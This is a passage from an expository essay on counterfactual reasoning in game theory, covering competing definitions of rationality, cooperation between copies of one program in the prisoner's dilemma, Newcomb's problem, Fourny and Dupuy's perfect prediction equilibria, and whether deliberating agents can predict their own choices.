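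Shin (1992) described a player's state of mind by her certainty about her own choice and the probabilities she assigns to the others' choices, and defined a distance between such states. If she plays A, the closest state in which she plays B is one where she is certain of B and her probabilities for the others are unchanged. A player is rational by Shin's definition exactly when she is rational by Aumann's. This is not surprising, since Shin adopted independence as an axiom.

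Eduardo Zambrano (2004) evaluated both strategies using the beliefs the player would have if she deviated. Bonanno illustrates the difference with a game in which each player can, in effect, yield or insist. They get 2 each if both yield and nothing if both insist. If only one insists, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1.

Suppose both players insist, and player 1 correctly believes that player 2 insists. On Aumann's definition she is irrational, because yielding would give her 1 instead of 0. But suppose that in the closest state where she yields, she believes that player 2 yields too. Zambrano's definition uses this belief to compare her strategies. Against a player who yields, insisting gives her 4 and yielding gives her 2, so she counts as rational even though she expects to get 0. The two definitions agree if her beliefs about player 2 are the same in the closest state as in the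 actual one.

Zambrano's definition doesn't make cooperation rational in the prisoner's dilemma. It lets player 1's beliefs about player 2 change, but it evaluates both of player 1's strategies under the same beliefs. Defecting is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, so it is better under any beliefs applied to both strategies. To justify cooperating, we have to evaluate cooperation on the assumption that player 2 cooperates, and defection on the assumption that player 2 defects.

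Oliver Board (2006) proposed a definition that permits this. For each state *ω*′ that player *i* considers possible, he looks up the closest state in which she plays the alternative strategy, and uses what the others do there. If *p*(*ω*′) is the probability that she gives to *ω*′, she is "causally rational" at *ω* if, for every alternative *t*ᵢ,

Σ *p*(*ω*′) *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ(*ω*), *s*₋ᵢ(*ω*′)) ≥ Σ *p*(*ω*′) *u*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ(*f*(*ω*′, *t*ᵢ)))

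where both sums run over the states in *B*ᵢ(*ω*) and *f* now selects a single state. Board proved that the believed version of independence is necessary and sufficient for this definition to coincide with Aumann's.

Without independence, causal rationality is compatible with cooperating. Bonanno shows this with a model that has four states.

| State | Player 1 | Player 2 | State that player 1 believes is actual | Closest state in which player 1 defects |
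|---|---|---|---|---|
| *α* | Cooperate | Cooperate | *β* | *δ* |
| *β* | Cooperate | Cooperate | *β* | *γ* |
| *γ* | Defect | Defect | *γ* | *γ* |
| *δ* | Defect | Cooperate | *δ* | *δ* |

Suppose the actual state is *α*. Player 1 believes it is *β*, so she expects 2 from cooperating. The closest state to *β* in which she defects is *γ*, where player 2 also defects, so she thinks defecting would have given her 1. She is therefore causally rational. In fact defecting would have given her 3, because the closest state to *α* in which she defects is *δ*, where player 2 still cooperates. If *β* were the actual state, she would have the same beliefs and they would all be true.

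Whether she should have believed this about player 2 is a separate question. A natural reason to believe it is that the players are alike.

### Two copies of one program

Suppose two machines run copies of the same program, and the payoff table works as before. Here `play` returns the payoff of the first copy:

```
PAYOFF = {("C", "C"): 2, ("C", "D"): 0,
          ("D", "C"): 3, ("D", "D"): 1}

def player():
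    return "C"

def play(first, second):
    return PAYOFF[first(), second()]
```

`play(player, player)` returns 2. If we edit `player` to return "D", the same call returns 1. No edit that keeps `player` deterministic can make the call return 3 or 0, because both copies always return the same letter. The argument for cooperating is that only the two equal outcomes are possible, and mutual cooperation is the better one.

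The copies must also receive the same input. If the input included the player's number, the same program could cooperate as player 1 and defect as player 2, producing an unequal result.

Defenders of defection point out that neither copy affects the other. The machines may be in different buildings with no connection between them. If one returned "D", nothing would change in the other building, so the other copy would still return "C" and the defector would get 3. Bonanno describes the general form of this argument, which is that even if we can be sure the players will choose alike, the unequal outcomes are still causally possible, and a rational player has to take them into account.

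The answer depends on how we imagine the first copy coming to defect.

| What we suppose | First copy | Second copy | First copy's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | C | C | 2 |
| A fault flips the first machine's output | D | C | 3 |
| Somebody edits the first copy only | D | C | 3 |
| Somebody edits the original before copying it | D | D | 1 |

One player's choice can vary while the other's stays fixed if we imagine a fault in one copy or an edit to it, but not if we imagine an edit to the original. Someone who favours cooperation could object that the fault and the single edit change the problem, since the two machines no longer run the same program correctly. But the program in the problem returns "C", so if we keep its text and rule out faults, both copies defecting is as impossible as one defecting alone. The argument that unequal outcomes are impossible therefore works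 only if the problem is described so that the program's text can vary but must be the same on both machines.

This description suits a programmer who writes one program for both machines. Writing "D" would get each machine 1 instead of 2, so no sensible theory recommends it. The description doesn't suit a programmer who can alter only one of the copies, since she could get 3 for that copy by making it defect.

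We can also treat one copy's choice as evidence about the other's. Let *r* be the probability that the second copy makes the same choice as the first, whether the first cooperates or defects. The first copy's expected payoff is 2*r* given that it cooperates and 3(1 − *r*) + *r* = 3 − 2*r* given that it defects, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff if *r* is above three quarters. Evidential decision theorists recommend acting on these values, whereas causal decision theorists ignore the correlation because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's.

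The correlation can disappear if we know the program. Suppose each machine returns the wrong letter 1 per cent of the time, independently of the other, and before reading the program we think it equally likely to give "C" or "D". The outputs then match with probability 0.99² + 0.01² ≈ 0.98, so the expected payoff is about 1.96 for cooperating and 1.04 for defecting. If we then read the program and find that it gives "C", a "D" from the first machine would have to be a fault, and the second machine would still cooperate with probability 0.99. The expected payoff is now 2.98 for defecting and 1.98 for cooperating. The evidential case for cooperating depends on not knowing what the program returns.

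### Alike without influence

Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green (1999) tried to combine the two sides by asking whether the players' choices could be necessarily the same and yet causally independent. They added a relation to the model that links *ω* to *ω*′ if everything that happens at *ω*′ is consistent with the laws of nature that hold at *ω*. Bonanno reports that they then suggested the players might resemble the pairs of particles discussed by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen. Measurements on such particles can give perfectly correlated results even when the particles are far apart and no signal passes between them. They concluded that this may be a coherent, though controversial, interpretation of identical choices.

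If the laws excluded unequal choices, player 2 would also defect in the closest lawful state where player 1 defects. The objective condition in the table above would then fail, even though neither player influenced the other. On this view, "the players don't affect each other" does not entail "the other's choice would have stayed the same", though the usual argument for defecting treats the two claims as equivalent.

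Copies of a program fit the proposal less well than entangled particles do. Their outputs agree because somebody gave both machines the same program. The laws of nature allow a fault in just one machine, so it is unlikely but physically possible for the outputs to differ.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn uses a common cause of this more ordinary kind. In what he calls a dependency equilibrium, a player may have a different belief about the other's choice for each choice of her own. Mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. According to Spohn, the players need only believe that something in the past may have caused both choices, not that there is a causal loop between their actions.

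Bonanno notes that most game theorists, like Stalnaker, already accept such beliefs when a third party holds them. In an example of Aumann's, player 3 expects players 1 and 2 to act alike because they went to the same business school, although he doesn't know what the school teaches. Bonanno concludes that a player's belief that her opponent will match her may be far-fetched but isn't necessarily irrational.

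The comparison overlooks that player 1 is making the choice herself. If player 3 learns that player 1 has cooperated, he can use this to predict player 2's choice, because he had no part in player 1's decision. Player 1 would have to predict player 2's choice from her own while she was still making it. Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about whether she may do so.

Other authors think the players don't even have to be copies. Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, argue that the symmetry of the situation makes cooperation rational for selfish players. Steven Brams and Lawrence Davis had already appealed to symmetry in the 1970s. One way to put the argument is that both players are rational and face the same problem, so they will reach the same answer, and the best shared answer is to cooperate.

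Even if two rational players will choose alike, it doesn't follow that they will cooperate, since both will defect if defecting is the rational choice. Nor does it follow that player 2 would defect if player 1 did, because player 1 might then be acting irrationally while player 2 remained rational. *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation* (Beckmann 2005) discusses counterfactual reasoning in this debate under the heading "the symmetry fallacy". Identical programs are a better case for cooperation than a symmetric payoff table, because their shared text gives a definite reason why their outputs would change together.

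### Players who expect others to notice

A player may also expect her opponent to respond because he might find out what she intends. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2018) gives the example of two firms that can each sue the other or refrain. Suing brings a small reward *r*, and being sued costs a much larger amount *p*. Each firm discusses its plans with its board and believes that, with probability *ε*, news of a lawsuit would leak and make the other firm sue as well.

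If the other firm will otherwise refrain, suing is worth *r* − *εp* and refraining is worth 0, so a firm should refrain if *εp* is larger than *r*. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 20, any leak probability above 5 per cent is enough to deter a suit.

Modelling this as a longer game with a stage at which plans leak would require strategies that cover an endless series of leaks, because the firms' responses could also leak, as could the responses to those. Halpern and Pass avoid this by using a selection function that picks the state in which everybody has finished adjusting. Their test for rationality is the same comparison as Board's, with no requirement that the other players' choices stay the same.

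Halpern and Pass limit what players can believe about how the others would react, since such beliefs might otherwise seem to justify any choice. They call their assumption *common counterfactual belief of rationality*. Under this assumption, each player is rational and believes that the others are rational and would remain so even if he switched strategies. Each player also believes that the others believe this, and so on. A player doesn't have to believe that he would still be rational after switching, since the switch might be a mistake.

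Under this assumption, if the others' strategies and beliefs would stay the same after one player switched strategies, the players can choose exactly the *rationalizable* strategies. We find these by deleting every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief about the others, then repeating this with the strategies that remain. In the prisoner's dilemma, only defecting is rationalizable.

When the selection function is unrestricted, a strategy has to be much worse before we can delete it. Strategy *s*ᵢ is *minimax dominated* if some other strategy *t*ᵢ satisfies

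min *u*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ, *τ*) > max *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *τ*)

where the minimum and maximum are taken over the others' remaining strategies *τ*. In other words, the worst result of *t*ᵢ is better than the best result of *s*ᵢ. Halpern and Pass prove that a set of strategies, one per player, is consistent with common counterfactual belief of rationality if and only if every strategy in it survives repeated deletion of minimax-dominated strategies.

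The belief that most favours a player keeping her strategy is that the others are now doing what suits her best and would do their worst if she switched. If switching looks better even then, no belief can justify keeping the strategy, so we delete it. We have to repeat the deletion because she must also expect the others' choices and reactions to be rational.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting can yield as little as 1 and cooperating as much as 2, so the assumption does not rule out cooperating. It does not rule out defecting either, because defecting can yield 3 and cooperating can yield 0. The assumption therefore allows every outcome of this game, including the one where one player cooperates and the other defects.

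It can be much more restrictive in other games. In an example from Halpern and Pass, two players each announce a whole number from 1 to *k*. Both receive the smaller number, and a player who announces the larger one gets an extra 0.5. Announcing 1 yields at most 1, while any other number yields at least 1.5, so we can delete 1. Announcing 2 then yields at most 2, while any higher number yields at least 2.5, so we can delete 2 as well. Repeating this step deletes every number except *k*.

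The prisoner's dilemma also has fewer possible outcomes if the players know each other's actual strategies. Each player must then get at least the payoff she could guarantee herself with the surviving strategies, which here is 1. This rules out one player cooperating while the other defects, because the cooperator would get 0 and knows that defecting would give her at least 1. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain, the same two outcomes that are possible for copies of one program.

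Two copies fit the model even though no information passes between them. If we let mutual defection be the closest state to mutual cooperation in which either copy defects, both copies count as rational when they cooperate. But we could also choose a selection function that changes only one copy's output, and cooperating would then be a mistake. Halpern and Pass's theorem identifies the choices that some counterfactual belief can justify, but it does not determine which belief fits the copies.

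Halpern and Pass suggest a more restrictive model, in which a player's beliefs about the others can change by at most *ε* when she considers switching. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma above requires a large *ε*. If player 1 is certain that player 2 will cooperate, but thinks her defection would make him defect with probability *ε*, defecting is worth 3 − 2*ε*. Cooperating is worth 2, so it is at least as good only if *ε* is at least one half. In the example of the two firms, an *ε* of only 5 per cent was enough because being sued was so costly.

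Valerio Capraro and Halpern have used translucency to explain why people cooperate in experiments where defecting is the dominant strategy. Suppose a player thinks that her partner will cooperate with probability *q*, and that if she defected, there is a probability *ε* that he would notice and defect too. Her expected payoff is 2*q* if she cooperates and *q*(3 − 2*ε*) + (1 − *q*) if she defects, so she should cooperate if *εq* is at least one half. If *q* is 0.8, *ε* must be at least 0.625. If the payoff from mutual cooperation were 2.5 instead of 2, that threshold would fall to 0.375. On this account, people should cooperate more often when the payoff from mutual cooperation is higher, which an experimenter can check.

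It is less clear why participants would expect their partners to notice. Halpern and Pass mention that guilt may show in a person's face or pupil size. Strangers choosing at separate computers can't see these signs, so a participant who fears exposure is mistaken, or is following a habit formed among people who could see her. A programmer would have no reason to give a program the same habit unless its opponent could detect what it was about to do.

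## What if a different choice would have been foreseen?

In Halpern and Pass's example, each firm thought that its plan to sue might leak. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy and the computer scientist Ghislain Fourny take this idea to its limit. In their theory, the other players foresee what a player does and would also have foreseen anything else she might have done.

The theory grew out of Newcomb's problem, named after the American theoretical physicist William Newcomb (New Statesman, 2025). In the usual version, an agent can take a closed box alone or take both it and an open box that holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor with a perfect record foresaw that she would take it alone, and nothing if he foresaw that she would take both.

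Causal decision theorists take both boxes, since this yields $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. *Can you control the past?* works through a case where the closed box has a 1% chance of being full, so the expected value is $10,000 for taking it alone and $11,000 for taking both. But if the predictor is right again, someone who takes only the closed box gets $1,000,000, while someone who takes both gets $1,000.

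In *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*, Weber (2016) makes the answer depend on how likely the agent thinks it is that the predictor learns her choice before filling the box. With these sums, a probability above 0.1 per cent would justify taking one box, assuming that her choice otherwise makes no difference to the contents. Taking only the closed box would then raise its expected contents by more than the $1,000 she gives up.

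Dupuy and Fourny instead leave the prediction in the past, where the choice can't cause it. They give a different answer to the question of what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

### Strong and weak free choice

Most of game theory assumes that anything correlated with a choice must be something the choice could have caused. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (Fourny, 2019) calls this strong free choice. A choice can't cause an earlier prediction, so under this assumption the prediction would have been the same whatever the agent chose. Nash equilibrium relies on this assumption when it varies one player's strategy and keeps the others' fixed. Fourny replaces it with weak free choice, under which the agent could have acted otherwise, but the predictor would then have predicted otherwise too.

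Suppose the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. The two assumptions disagree about what she would have got by taking both.

| | Prediction if she had taken both | Her winnings if she had taken both |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong free choice** | One box | $1,001,000 |
| **Weak free choice** | Both boxes | $1,000 |

If the agent is a program, each row corresponds to a different way of changing its output. Suppose the program returns "one box" and the predictor ran a copy of it yesterday to make his prediction. If a fault today changed the output to "both boxes", the closed box would still be full and the program would get $1,001,000. If the programmer had written code that returns "both boxes" before the prediction, the copy would have returned "both boxes" too, so the closed box would be empty and the program would get $1,000.

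In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny (2017) argues that Newcomb's problem doesn't specify which counterfactual applies. To make his own reading more intuitive, he suggests that the agent may be unable to tell whether she is making the real decision or is part of the predictor's simulation. He and his co-authors conclude elsewhere that people who take one box and people who take both are equally rational but start from different assumptions. Causal decision theorists would disagree, since they think the prediction would have been the same if the agent had chosen differently.

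Dupuy had studied this way of thinking earlier, in *Temps et rationalité* (1994). He examined behaviour that others had called irrational, such as weakness of will and the sunk cost fallacy, and described the agents as giving themselves a power over the past. In 2000 he proposed the projected equilibrium for players who reason this way. He conjectured that it always exists, is unique and is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. In this theory, the past would have been different if the player had chosen differently, although nobody causes anything in the past, as in Bicchieri and Green's comparison with entangled particles.

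Fourny's calculation for Newcomb's problem gives the same values as evidential decision theory, but he regards it as a separate theory. Evidential decision theory uses the probability that the box is full given that the agent takes both boxes. This probability is undefined once the agent is certain that she will take only one box, because she has ruled out every state in which she takes both. Fourny uses the closest state in which she takes both, even if she has ruled it out. In the last section, reading the program removed the evidential case for cooperating with a copy, but it would not affect a case based on Fourny's counterfactual.

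### Endings that nobody could foresee

Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, apply weak free choice to finite games with perfect information, no chance moves and no ties, meaning that no player gets the same payoff from two different endings. They assume that everybody knows in advance how the game will end, then look for an ending the players would still bring about with this knowledge.

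In the three-move centipede game, for example, backward induction has player 1 take at once for payoffs of (1, 0). Suppose instead that everybody foresees that player 1 will pass and player 2 will take, for payoffs of (0, 2). Player 1 can get 1 instead of 0 by taking at the first move, so she would, and the game would not end at (0, 2). Nobody can correctly foresee an ending that the players would prevent if they foresaw it. Fourny and his co-authors compare this contradiction to the story of a time traveller who kills his own grandfather.

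Without (0, 2), the possible endings after a pass are (3, 1) and (2, 4). Both give Player 1 more than the 1 she gets by taking at once, so she passes. Player 2 must also pass, because taking would lead to the excluded ending. Player 1 then takes at the third move, since 3 is better than 2. The game ends at (3, 1), and both players do better than under backward induction.

The general method has two rules, which apply only at points that play is already known to reach:

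1. Discard an ending if the player who moves there has another branch on which every remaining ending would give her more.
2. If every remaining ending on one branch is better for her than every remaining ending on the others, she chooses that branch, and play reaches the next point.

Applying these rules can take many rounds in a large game, so Fourny and colleagues also give a faster algorithm. Starting from the root, we find the branch that contains the mover's highest remaining payoff. Let *M* be the most she could get on any other branch. We discard the other branches, along with every ending on the chosen branch that gives her less than *M*, then repeat the process at the next point. In the three-move game, this gives the same result as before.

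| Point | Branch with the mover's highest payoff | *M* | Endings discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move, player 1 | Pass (3) | 1 | (1, 0) and (0, 2) |
| Second move, player 2 | Pass, the only branch left | None | None |
| Third move, player 1 | Take (3) | 2 | (2, 4) |

Fourny and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has exactly one perfect prediction equilibrium. At each point, the mover's best remaining ending survives, because no other branch can guarantee her more. If endings survived on two different branches, the first rule would discard the one that is worst for the mover, because every surviving ending on the other branch would give her more. So endings can survive on only one branch.

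The equilibrium is also provably Pareto optimal. If another ending were better for both players, we must have discarded it at some point because the mover could guarantee herself more. But the equilibrium would give her even less, so we would have discarded the equilibrium too.

A player can do worse under perfect prediction than under backward induction, even though the outcome of perfect prediction is Pareto optimal. Fourny and colleagues list the 18 ways in which two players can rank the endings of a game where player 1 either stops or lets player 2 choose between two endings. The two methods give the same outcome in 15 of them. In two of the other three, player 2 does worse under perfect prediction.

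Backward induction has to assume that players would choose rationally at points that play never reaches, which led to the paradox about player 2's response to a pass. Here, we consider a player's decision only after showing that play reaches it. An unchosen branch matters only for its payoffs. In the three-move game, player 1 is supposed to pass, so player 2 doesn't have to explain a surprising move.

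The equilibrium is therefore a path through the tree, with no instructions for points off the path and no assumption that players would be rational there. A programmer needs instructions for those points too, because a fault may take the game off the path and the program still has to return a move.

### When the players can't see each other's moves

Fourny extends the idea to simultaneous games with the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium, which rests on two assumptions. Under *necessary knowledge of strategies*, the players know one another's choices and would have known them even if those choices had been different. Under *necessary rationality*, every player is rational and would have been rational even if somebody had chosen differently.

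In both Halpern and Pass's model and Fourny's, players in the prisoner's dilemma who know one another's choices can't end up with only one of them cooperating. Fourny's model also rules out mutual defection, which leaves only mutual cooperation. If a player defected, knowing that both would defect, she could reason that she would have got 2 instead of 1 by cooperating, because the outcome that gives her 0 is impossible.

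In general, an outcome *σ* survives a round if, for every player *i*,

*u*ᵢ(*σ*) ≥ max min *u*ᵢ(*τ*ᵢ, *τ*₋ᵢ)

where the maximum is over player *i*'s remaining strategies *τ*ᵢ, and the minimum is over the others' choices *τ*₋ᵢ for which the outcome has survived so far. In other words, each player must get at least what she could guarantee herself, given the outcomes already excluded. We repeat this until nothing more changes.

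In 1983, Douglas Hofstadter derived mutual cooperation from the symmetry argument described in the last section. He called this reasoning *superrationality*. Fourny's procedure doesn't use symmetry, so it can also handle games in which the players have different payoffs.

The step that excludes mutual defection depends on necessary rationality. If a defector had cooperated, we assume she would still have been rational and would have known the result, so she couldn't have ended up with 0. Halpern and Pass's assumption allows mutual defection because it doesn't require the player who switches to remain rational.

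Fourny proves that a game without ties has at most one Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium, and that this equilibrium is Pareto optimal if it exists. But some games have none. In one such game, two friends choose separately between a concert and a play. They would rather be together, but one prefers the concert and the other prefers the play.

| | Player 2: Concert | Player 2: Play |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Concert** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
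| **Player 1: Play** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Each friend can guarantee a payoff of 1 by choosing their own favourite, which excludes (0, 0). Each can then guarantee 2 by choosing the other's favourite, because the only outcome left for that choice is being together. This excludes (1, 1). Now player 1 could guarantee 3 by choosing the concert, and player 2 could guarantee 3 by choosing the play. Both remaining outcomes are excluded in the same round, because player 1 would not choose the play if a meeting there were foreseen, and player 2 would not choose the concert if a meeting there were foreseen.

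If player 1 chose first and player 2 saw her choice, the friends would both go to the concert. With perfect information, only one player at a time can discard endings, and her own favourite always remains. When the friends choose without seeing each other's moves, each can discard the other's favourite. Fourny generated about 205 million random two-player games with three strategies per player, and about two thirds of them had an equilibrium.

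His 2019 paper covers games in which players see some earlier moves but not others. An *information set* is a group of points that the player who moves there can't tell apart. Play must reach an information set if every remaining ending lies below some point in it. At each of these sets, we find the most that the player could guarantee herself, discard every ending that gives her less, and repeat. Games with perfect information and simultaneous games are both special cases. As in simultaneous games, there is at most one equilibrium if there are no ties, and there may be none.

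### Why doesn't player 2 take the 2?

Once player 1 has passed in the three-move game, player 2 can take and get 2. If he passes, player 1 will take at the third move, leaving him with 1. Player 1 can no longer change her first move, so he seems to have no reason to give up half his payoff.

Fourny and colleagues answer this objection for a similar game. Applied to the three-move game, their answer is that if player 2 were going to take, player 1 would have foreseen it and taken first, so player 2 would never have had the move. Since player 2 does have the move, he can't be going to take. They describe a player in this position as forbidding herself the other option because her reasoning has shown it to be illogical.

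However, the agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't know whether the closed box is full, whereas player 2 has already seen player 1 pass, which is like seeing the million in the box. Suppose player 1's foresight is right 99 per cent of the time. Before the game, player 2 can expect a payoff of 0.99 if he is going to pass and 0.02 if he is going to take, so he has good reason to want to be someone who passes. But once player 1 has passed, taking gives him 2 and passing gives him 1. Even an evidential decision theorist would take at that point, because his choice is no longer evidence of what she did.

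The argument that taking is impossible therefore requires infallible foresight. Fourny and colleagues reply that the players need only believe in perfect foresight. But then player 1 should pass only if she thinks the probability that player 2 holds this belief is above the earlier threshold of one third.

Even with perfect foresight, what player 2 would get by taking depends on which facts we keep the same.

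| What we keep the same | What happens if player 2 takes | His payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's pass | She failed to foresee his move | 2 |
| Her perfect foresight | She takes at the first move | 0 |
| Both | This is impossible | Undefined |

If we keep only her foresight, passing is better for player 2, who gets 1 instead of 0. If we keep both facts, passing is the only move left. The two readings agree in the three-move game, and the paper's explanation of its equilibrium draws on both. The paper compares a player's relation to the past with a firm's relation to its rival when the firm commits first and takes the rival's reaction into account, which fits the second row. But the paper's rules delete options, which fits the third.

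The two readings recommend the same move if we change the entry game so that the incumbent gets 1.5 from a fight instead of −1. It still gets 1 by accommodating and 2 if the entrant stays out. If we keep the entry fixed, the incumbent does better by fighting, since 1.5 is more than 1. If we keep the entrant's foresight, the incumbent again does better by fighting, because the entrant would have foreseen the fight and stayed out, giving the incumbent 2. Backward induction also has the entrant stay out.

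The perfect prediction equilibrium gives a different result. The first rule discards the fight because it would give the entrant −1, which is less than the 0 it gets by staying out. Accommodation is then the only outcome left after entry, and it gives the entrant 1, so the entrant goes in. The incumbent accommodates and gets 1, although everybody knows it would rather fight. This payoff ranking is one of the two in which the second player does worse than under backward induction.

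Suppose the incumbent is a program that returns "Fight" when it receives "In", and the entrant can read its code. The entrant foresees that the incumbent would fight, so it stays out, and no prediction fails. To exclude this result, Fourny and colleagues would have to call the incumbent's program irrational, even though it gets 2 and the program they recommend would get 1.

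## Can an agent weigh its options if it already knows which it will take?

The entrant in that example can read the incumbent's code. If it also read its own code, it would work out that it was going to stay out, and material conditionals could no longer help it compare its moves.

Several philosophers conclude that an agent can't know what she will do while she is still deciding. On their view, an option is open to her because she has not settled on an action and does not know which she will take. Options can be open in this sense even if determinism is true, since a program's text may fix an output that the program has not yet computed.

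### Does deliberation rule out prediction?

Bonanno collects several statements of the view. Carl Ginet claimed in 1962 that a person cannot know what she will decide before she decides it. Wolfgang Spohn proposed in 1977 that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the agent's own acts, and Isaac Levi later coined the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Spohn's rule is stricter than Ginet's claim. An agent who thinks she is 70 per cent likely to go in doesn't know that she will, but the rule still excludes that probability from the model.

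One objection is that people know a good deal about their own future choices. Most of us, in Itzhak Gilboa's example, are sure we won't jump out of the window. Gilboa replies that we should treat tomorrow's choice as made by a different "agent" of the same person, much as Selten treated a player's successive turns. We can then have beliefs about what that agent will choose, but not about the choice we are making now. In the centipede game, player 1 may therefore predict at the first move that she would take at the third move, but not that she is about to take at the first.

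Spohn and Levi supported the ban on probabilities with an argument about betting. We can often measure how probable someone thinks an event is by asking what she would pay for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. Suppose Ann is choosing between tea and coffee, and tea is worth 50 cents more to her. If we offer her a ticket that pays a dollar when she has coffee, she should buy it at any price below 50 cents and then order coffee, however unlikely she was to order it before. The price she would pay depends on her preferences and doesn't measure a probability.

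In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Wlodek Rabinowicz finds this argument unconvincing, along with the claim that such probabilities would be useless for choosing. The ticket gives Ann a new reason to have coffee, so she may have a probability of having coffee even if the ticket can't measure it. A probability that is useless for one choice may be useful for another. For example, a firm that hasn't decided whether to enter a market may use its probability of entering to decide how much stock to order.

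James Joyce replied to Levi in the same year, in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions*. Levi had complained that causal decision theory requires agents to predict their own acts. Joyce denied that it does, but also argued that agents can make such predictions and need them to reach a decision. In his view, an agent's beliefs about her own decisions seem paradoxical because they are self-fulfilling, meaning that she can make either belief true by adopting it.

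Yang Liu and Huw Price defend Levi's slogan in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2020), but think much of the dispute is about words. If we define degrees of belief by betting behaviour, as Frank Ramsey did, a deliberating agent has none about her own act, though it is easy to extend Ramsey's model so that she has some. Joyce himself holds that an agent who regards herself as free need not fit her beliefs about her own acts to her earlier evidence about them. Liu and Price think this amounts to Levi's thesis in other terms. If so, both sides can agree that the entrant may still consider going in, despite evidence that it always stays out.

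### "If I do" and "if I did"

The view also affects which conditionals an agent should use. In Bonanno's example, someone wants to avoid the evening traffic. "If I leave the office at four, I will not be stuck" makes sense while he is still deciding. "If I had left at four, I would not have been stuck" makes sense only later, and implies that he stayed.

Keith DeRose argues in *The Conditionals of Deliberation* (2010) that people deliberate with conditionals of the form "if I do". He counts "if I were to leave at four" among these, and thinks the "were" merely draws attention to the possibility that the speaker won't leave. An agent who deliberates this way needs only some belief about what will happen if she takes each option she still considers possible. She doesn't need to look for the closest state in which she does something she isn't going to do.

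Indicative and counterfactual conditionals can support different choices. For a program playing against its copy, "if I defect, it will defect" favours cooperating, while "if I defected, it would still cooperate" favours defecting. DeRose's proposal avoids one difficulty about counterfactuals but leaves open whether a conditional based only on the copies' shared text is a good reason to cooperate.

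### Beliefs held before the choice

In the standard models from the earlier sections, a player knows her own choice, so she makes that same choice in every state she considers possible. To specify what would happen if she chose differently, the modeller has to add a selection function or, as Aumann did, hold the others' strategies fixed.

*Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games* (Bonanno 2018) instead removes the player's knowledge of her own choice. At each point *h* that play reaches in a state *ω*, the player who moves has a set *B*ₕ(*ω*) of states she considers possible. Like Bob with his two taps, she must consider each of her actions possible. She therefore has a belief about what will follow each action, but none about which action she will choose.

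Let *u*(*ω*) be her payoff in state *ω*. She believes that action *b* is better than action *a* if

*u*(*ω*₁) < *u*(*ω*₂)

for all *ω*₁ and *ω*₂ in *B*ₕ(*ω*) such that she takes *a* in *ω*₁ and *b* in *ω*₂. In other words, the best result she expects from *a* is worse than the worst she expects from *b*. She is rational at *h* unless she believes that some other action is better than the one she takes.

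In the entry game, suppose that in every state the entrant considers only *α* and *β* possible, so it expects 0 from staying out and −1 from entering. If the incumbent gets to move, it considers both *β* and *γ* possible.

| State | What happens | Is the entrant rational? | Is the incumbent rational? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *α* | Out | Yes | It does not move |
| *β* | In, then Fight | No | No |
| *γ* | In, then Accommodate | No | Yes |

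The entrant has the same beliefs in all three states. Because it expects a fight, staying out in *α* is rational and entering in *β* and *γ* is irrational, even though it gets 1 in *γ*. In a standard model, the entrant would know its own move, so its beliefs in *α* and *β* would have to differ.

An odd consequence is that a player can't be sure that the choice she is about to make is rational. In *α*, for example, the entrant considers *β* possible, and its move in *β* is irrational. Bonanno accepts this because the player doesn't yet know what she will choose. She can still believe that everyone who moves after her will be rational.

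### Equilibrium without strategies

Bonanno uses these models to characterize the outcomes of Nash equilibria. He imposes three conditions at every point that play reaches:

- The player's beliefs are correct, meaning that the actual state is among those she considers possible.
- She is rational.
- She is certain what will follow each of her actions.

He proves that if no player moves more than once, a play of the game can satisfy these conditions if and only if some Nash equilibrium leads to it. All three conditions hold in *α*, and Out is the outcome of the equilibrium (Out, Fight).

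The restriction to one move each is necessary because a player takes her own later choices as given. Suppose a single player can stop and get 1, or continue and then choose between 0 and 2. If she expects to choose 0 later, stopping is rational and all three conditions hold. Gilboa's restriction allows this expectation because it concerns a later choice. But stopping is not an equilibrium, because she could get 2 instead by planning to continue and then choose 2.

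To get the outcomes of backward induction, Bonanno adds a condition on the first player's beliefs. She must believe that after each of her actions, the next player will have correct beliefs, be rational and be certain what follows each action, and will believe the same of the player after him, and so on. *α* fails this condition because the entrant expects the incumbent to fight, which would be irrational. If the entrant instead considers *α* and *γ* possible, it expects a payoff of 1 from going in, and *γ* meets all the conditions. The result also covers games with ties and games in which players move several times.

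Because these models contain no counterfactuals, they can't always show that a player's belief is false. Suppose the incumbent's program would in fact accommodate. The players' actual strategies are then (Out, Accommodate), which is not a Nash equilibrium, because the entrant could get 1 by going in. But *α* records only that the entrant stays out, so the entrant's belief that going in would lead to a fight still counts as correct. Calling that belief false would require a fact about what would have happened if the entrant had gone in. Bonanno notes that a selection function could supply such facts, but sees little value in adding one, because a choice can be rational even if the belief behind it is mistaken.

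For simultaneous moves, independence is again an explicit condition. Bonanno (2014), in *A doxastic behavioral characterization of generalized backward induction*, requires that a player who considers it possible that she takes one action while the others do *x* also consider it possible that she takes any other action while they do *x*. Without this condition, a player in the prisoner's dilemma could rationally cooperate because she expected the other player to match her choice. So assuming that a player doesn't know her own choice doesn't settle whether she may expect a copy to match it.

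### Knowing the plan

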